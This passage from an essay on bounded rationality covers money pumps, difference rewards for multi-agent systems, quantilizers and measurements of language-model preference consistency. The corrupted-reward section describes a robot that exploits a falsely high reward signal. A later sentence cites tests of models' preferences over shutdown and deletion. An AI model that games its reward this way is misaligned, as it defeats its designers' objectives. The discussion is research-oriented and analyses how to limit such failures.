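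Boschetti's examples show convincingly that no single *rule* is best everywhere. They are weaker evidence that the *standard* for judging rules has to change, since he compares the rules in every game by the same two measures, the returns to individuals and to the group. Bounded optimality already allows a different program to be best in each environment. Boschetti anticipates this reply and answers that an agent's choice affects the group, which in turn affects the agent. This exposes a gap in the definition of bounded optimality, because when everyone is adapting, *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) has no definite value until we specify which programs the others run, and the best program for one agent may change as soon as the others respond. The definition also doesn't specify whether *V* should measure the success of the boat or of the fleet.

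### Money pumps

One standard, that preferences should be consistent, does not seem to depend on the problem. Suppose a photographer chooses the sharper of two cameras unless it is more than 100 grams heavier, in which case she chooses the lighter one. Camera A weighs 300 grams, B weighs 400 and C weighs 500, and each is sharper than the one before. She therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. A dealer can exploit this with what philosophers call a money pump. He charges her €1 for each swap, from A to B, B to C and C back to A, and she ends up with the camera she started with and €3 less.

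People with inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in a similar way. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) recalls the established result that an agent who doesn't update by Bayes's rule can accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a man thinks that dark clouds have a 50% chance of appearing and that rain would then be 80% likely, but he will lower the 80% to 60% if he sees clouds. He pays 80 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, with a refund if there are no clouds. If clouds appear, he sells the ticket back for 60 cents, losing 20 cents. He also accepts an even bet that pays him 10 cents if there are clouds and costs him 10 cents if there aren't. He loses 10 cents overall whether or not clouds appear, although he considered every trade fair when he made it.

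The argument shows only that the photographer could lose money. For that to happen, a dealer has to know her preferences and keep offering the right swaps, and she has to keep accepting them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences violate expected-utility theory. Her rule also saves effort, and Tversky suggested in 1969 that a method that violates transitivity may be better once you count how hard the options are to evaluate. The animal whose food choices went in circles is even safer, because it ranks whole meals consistently.

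Money pumps are also less effective against people who can't rank every pair of options. Someone might be unable to decide between a job in Paris and one in Rome, even if Paris raises its offer by €100 a month. She might swap the better-paid Paris job for the one in Rome, then swap Rome for Paris at the original salary, and end up €100 a month worse off. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports, Thornley pointed out that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. *Absolutist AI* (2023) likewise notes that agents with such gaps in their preferences may end up with a needlessly bad outcome but don't have to. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a fully rational agent may also look boundedly rational if it is forced to choose between options it can't compare.

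Finally, consistency is no guarantee of good sense. The forecaster who never noticed that the coin alternated had perfectly consistent beliefs.

### Mistakes by every standard

The photographer's rule may be a sensible shortcut in a shop, but none of these defences applies if she keeps paying the dealer after going round the circle several times. She could notice the pattern with little effort, her stubbornness doesn't earn her better offers, and only the dealer gains.

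The AI commuters in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment made a comparable mistake when they stayed on the crowded road. An agent that switched alone would have saved more than an hour and slightly shortened the trips of everyone still on that road. The agents' hardware allowed a much better rule, since occasionally trying the other road after a run of bad trips takes hardly any computation.

Bob bets on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and he can claim only that he is consistent. If he still thinks the coin is fair after about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, he is ignoring a result that a fair coin would produce less than once in a billion runs of that length. He could easily have counted the heads. The money he loses goes to Ann, so the two of them together gain nothing from his error.

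The overconfident investor in De Long and colleagues' model is harder to judge, because her mistake makes her richer but worse off by her own preferences. Someone could still call her rational by saying that her beliefs were correct and she minded risk less. In the earlier example, she had a risk aversion of 3, believed the variance was half its true value and put all her money into the stock. She would have bought the same amount with correct beliefs and a risk aversion of 1.5, so we can't tell from her purchases which description is true. We would need separate evidence of how much she expected the price to vary.

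## Should machines be built to be perfectly rational?

Someone who builds a machine can choose its goal and its program, and often how many copies will run, whereas an economist studying an investor has to guess what the investor believes and wants. Some researchers think machines should come as close as possible to perfect rationality, while others want the best program that the hardware can run. Still others would choose each agent's rule for its effect on the whole population, even if the agent could do better by breaking the rule.

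### From the perfect agent to the useful population

According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, much of the debate in AI is about achieving perfect rationality. They distinguish this from "calculative rationality", in which a program would eventually find the best action but might do so too late. They suggest that striving for perfect rationality may be futile, partly because of the halting problem. No general method can determine whether any given program will finish, so a machine can't always determine whether more computation will produce an answer.

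An unreachable ideal can still be a useful guide, but moving a machine closer to perfect rationality can make its results worse. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a slow mail sorter does worse with its most accurate rule because it misses too many deadlines.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore lean towards bounded optimality, although they say it is often difficult to attain. They also list seemingly irrational behaviours that can be optimal, most of which fit the same goal. For example, a robot that calculates where a ball will land needs the ball's speed and angle, among other things, but one that runs towards the ball while watching it needs only the angle of its gaze. A designer looking for the best feasible program might well choose the second robot without believing that irrationality is useful.

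One behaviour on their list fits less well. Goto and colleagues designed learning agents that sometimes take an action they expect to be bad, so that they have a chance of escaping a poor Nash equilibrium. The agent that does this bears the immediate loss, but everyone may benefit.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, question whether designers should start from individual agents. They argue that definitions of an agent borrow too much from human psychology, and that researchers should pay more attention to how whole systems behave. Their examples include ant colonies, schools of fish and Xenobots, which are clusters of living cells that can move and repair themselves. They conclude that "optimal system performance does not demand optimality from its component units".

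The examples support that conclusion, which is weaker than the claim that imperfect parts are better. Gardner and Baulin also acknowledge that relying less on predefined agents could make a system harder to evaluate, explain and control.

### Making agents choose differently

Many of the failures in earlier sections happened because agents responded in the same way. A designer can prevent this by having each agent choose partly at random. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an argument by Icard that randomising can make sense when working out the best action takes resources or when memory is limited. Randomising also requires no communication between agents.

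However, random choices are wasteful. A program that explores at random keeps returning to situations it has already explored, and drivers who toss coins rarely split evenly between two roads. Random choices also make faults harder to reproduce unless the designer records the random numbers. The agents' random numbers must be independent, because fifty copies of an agent that start from the same seed will all draw the same number and take the same road.

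Another option is to use different models, but models from different companies may not differ much. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers in *AI Revealed Preferences*. When the models could write about anything, another model labelled 84% of their 400 essays "contemplative". When they chose which questions to answer, two models' rankings of ten types of question typically had a correlation of about 0.79. For tasks from different occupations, the correlation was 0.5 to 0.6. With internet access and other tools, the models chose quite different activities. The variety a designer gets therefore depends on the task, so she would have to measure how often the models make the same choice in hers. She may also have to include models that perform worse than the best one available.

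Diverse models can also help filter out harmful answers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that draws an answer from one of several models at random and is likely to reject it if some of the others would rarely give it. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. Stricter settings make harmful answers less likely but produce more refusals. The method offers little protection if all the models tend to give the same harmful answer. It also favours answers that the models have in common, so it does not suit agents that need to make different choices from one another.

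### Rewarding what each agent adds

Instead of changing how agents choose, a designer can change what they are trying to achieve. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, describe rewards of this kind. In the simplest version, an agent's "difference reward" is the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent:

*D<sub>i</sub>* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*<sub>−*i*</sub>)

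Here *z* stands for everyone's choices, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub> for the same choices with agent *i* removed, and *G* for the group's result.

Suppose ten programs share a data link. If *n* of them use it, each gets a speed of 10 − *n*, so the total speed is *n*(10 − *n*).

| Programs using the link | Speed of each | Total speed | Difference reward of each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
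| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

If each program is rewarded only for its own speed, programs keep joining until nine are on the link and their total speed is 9. With difference rewards, they stop at five, which gives the highest total. A sixth program could get a speed of 4 by joining, but it would slow each of the other five by 1, so its reward would be −1, compared with zero for staying off the link.

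An agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the group's result, because nothing it does affects the part that is subtracted. Giving every agent the group's total as its reward would have the same advantage, but agents would find it hard to learn from. If there are 100 such links with ten programs each, and every program decides at random whether to join, the total speed has a standard deviation of about 34, while one program's choice changes it by at most 9. A program's difference reward depends only on its own link and, when it joins, has a standard deviation of 3. Tumer and Wolpert compare the problem to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees of large ones can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

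In simulations of variants of the El Farol problem, agents with difference rewards did orders of magnitude better than agents rewarded with the group's total. In a data network, agents with difference rewards also achieved substantially higher throughput than the best possible system based on shortest paths, even though that system had information the agents lacked.

These agents try to maximise their rewards, and the group benefits when they do it well. A designer can therefore choose rules for the good of the population without making the agents irrational. If she can set the agents' goals, she has less reason to make their reasoning worse.

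Difference rewards guarantee only that no agent can improve the group's result by changing its choice alone. The four friends stuck in one room in the earlier example would stay there, because the group's total falls if any one of them leaves. Some randomness can still help in such cases. Tumer and Wolpert report that combining their rewards with simulated annealing beat annealing alone by more than a factor of 100.

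The main difficulty is finding out what would have happened without the agent, which requires either rerunning the situation or modelling it (*From Reasoning to Agentic*, 2026). *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to pairs of language models that solve maths problems together. A shared reward can lead one model to leave the work to the other, so the method compares the pair's result with the result when one of them is removed. This often improved performance, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

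*The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that such comparisons can be exact if the record of a team's work contains everything needed to restart it from any point. They can still require a lot of computation. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the computation needed to estimate each message's contribution grows with the length of the record and the number of messages.

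A designer also has to control the rewards of all the agents, which a company can do for its own robots but not for its competitors' programs. A price can sometimes have the same effect. With a toll of 4.5, five programs would use the data link, because the fifth would gain 0.5 and a sixth would lose 0.5.

But whoever sets the price may have other aims. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) proposes a model in which the bar learns to set prices that maximise its long-run profit. A profit-seeking owner of the data link would charge just under 5. Five programs would still join and the total speed would still be 25, but the owner would take almost all the benefit.

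### When the objective is wrong

Difference rewards depend on the designer having described the right result. If the description is wrong, strong optimisation can do harm even when there is only one agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose reward signal is falsely high in the shower. If the robot maximises the signal perfectly, it may go to the shower and stay there.

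The paper proposes a robot that looks for many places with a high signal and picks one at random. Suppose the shower is worth 0 but appears to be worth 1, and there are 100 other places with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the robot picks at random among the places that appear to be worth at least 0.9, it has about a 90% chance of avoiding the shower, and its expected true reward is above 0.8.

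This robot is a version of a quantilizer, which was proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often careful people would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. The formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also covers ties at the threshold, where the tied actions share the remaining probability in proportion to the trusted distribution.

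The method limits harm that the designer forgot to include in the objective. If an action has probability *p*(*a*) under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most *p*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the action's hidden cost, and is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most

Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*),

which is 1/*q* times the expected cost under the trusted distribution.

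Suppose a company's staff would be equally likely to propose any of 1,000 marketing plans, with predicted profits spread evenly from zero to €1 million. The plan with the highest predicted profit is illegal and would lead to a €1 million fine, which the program doesn't account for.

| Fraction *q* | Average predicted profit | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (any plan the staff might propose) | €500,000 | €1,000 |
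| 10% | €950,000 | €10,000 |
| 1% | €995,000 | €100,000 |
| 0.1% (only the top plan) | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

Of these four settings, 10% is best once the fine is included, but a designer who doesn't know about the fine can't tell. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this objection, noting that stronger selection seems to keep improving performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The paper also raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from, and notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep sampling this way when it improves itself or builds another agent.

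The bound also applies to a single decision. With *q* at 10%, the program has a 1% chance of picking the illegal plan each time. If it makes 100 such decisions independently, it has a 63% chance of picking an illegal plan at least once.

Quantilizers offer little protection against crowding. Suppose each of ten human drivers independently has a 10% chance of taking a shortcut that becomes gridlocked only if all ten take it, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening. If the shortcut looks like the fastest route, ten quantilizers with *q* at 10% will all take it every time. When harm depends on what several agents do together, the bound on its probability is multiplied by 1/*q* for each agent, so ten of these quantilizers can make the harm 10 billion times as likely.

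A quantilizer is non-rational by the standard of its written objective because it often doesn't choose the action with the highest expected utility. But a designer who suspects that the objective is wrong may have good reason to build one. If she could estimate how likely each kind of error was, an ordinary optimiser could take those probabilities into account. A quantilizer is useful when she can't estimate them but trusts a particular distribution of actions.

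### The case against deliberate imperfection

An imperfect machine may be easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues mention the risk that someone could use a model's unstable preferences to lead it through a series of losing trades, as with the photographer and her cameras. This objection applies more to contradictory preferences than to randomness, since nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random in matching pennies.

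Imperfect machines may also be hard to predict. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that we can't trust an agent if its choice in one situation does little to help us predict its choice in another. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's errors into bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance, which comes from answering inconsistently, and compares failures caused by variance to industrial accidents. Adding randomness to prevent crowding also adds variance, so designers should limit the randomness to decisions where crowding is a problem.

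Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that some people may feel more comfortable with a slightly unpredictable machine, but others may consider it incompetent. They cite research showing that people lose trust in algorithms much more readily than in other people.

Finally, an imperfection may have no benefit. Machines already pick up human biases from their training data, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe harmful results in image recognition and language processing. Randomness that helps in small amounts can also do harm in larger amounts, as it did with the bots in the colouring puzzles.

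### How consistent are language models?

Researchers have recently measured how often language models contradict themselves. One common method is to look for circular preferences among triples of options. A model that answered at random would show them in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that circular preferences became much rarer as models grew, occurring in less than 1% of triples for the largest models.

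Models in that study stated which of two outcomes they preferred, whereas Wang and colleagues had models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). However, some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 (not statistically significant) for occupational tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models, because a preference that depends on the order of the options is also incoherent. Such a preference is also easy to exploit, since whoever asks the question can choose the order.

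Language models can avoid cyclic preferences and still be inconsistent in other ways. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing between investment portfolios scored from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000 on transitivity but violated independence from irrelevant alternatives.

Ajayi and colleagues used a harder test. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a more desirable outcome than the one before, and had models compare every statement with 30 others from outside its ladder. A consistent model should choose a higher rung over an outside statement at least as often as it chooses a lower one. On average, the models did this all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases, although they chose the higher of two rungs about 97% of the time when comparing them directly.

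Larger models were not always more consistent in this test. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed in 25%, 54% and 41% of cases. Reasoning raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 80% to 71%.

The test has a weakness, because a model fails if it shows one small dip but passes if its choices don't respond to the ladder at all. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80% with reasoning, but its choices changed little from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Its score may therefore partly reflect insensitivity to the ladder, and some other models' low scores may reflect minor fluctuations.

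*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found even less consistency when it tested eight models on trade-offs involving things like shutdown, deletion and free time. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. More capable models thus seem to have fewer circular preferences, but it is not clear that their values are more coherent in general.

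*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that varying answers are not irrational in themselves. Suppose a model always ranks A above B and B above C, but answers 10% of questions wrong by chance. If it compares each pair once, its answers will form a cycle 9% of the time. Researchers therefore have to repeat the questions to tell a contradictory preference from an occasional slip.

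Consistency can also be unhelpful when agents need to choose differently, because models that all reliably prefer the same road will crowd onto it.
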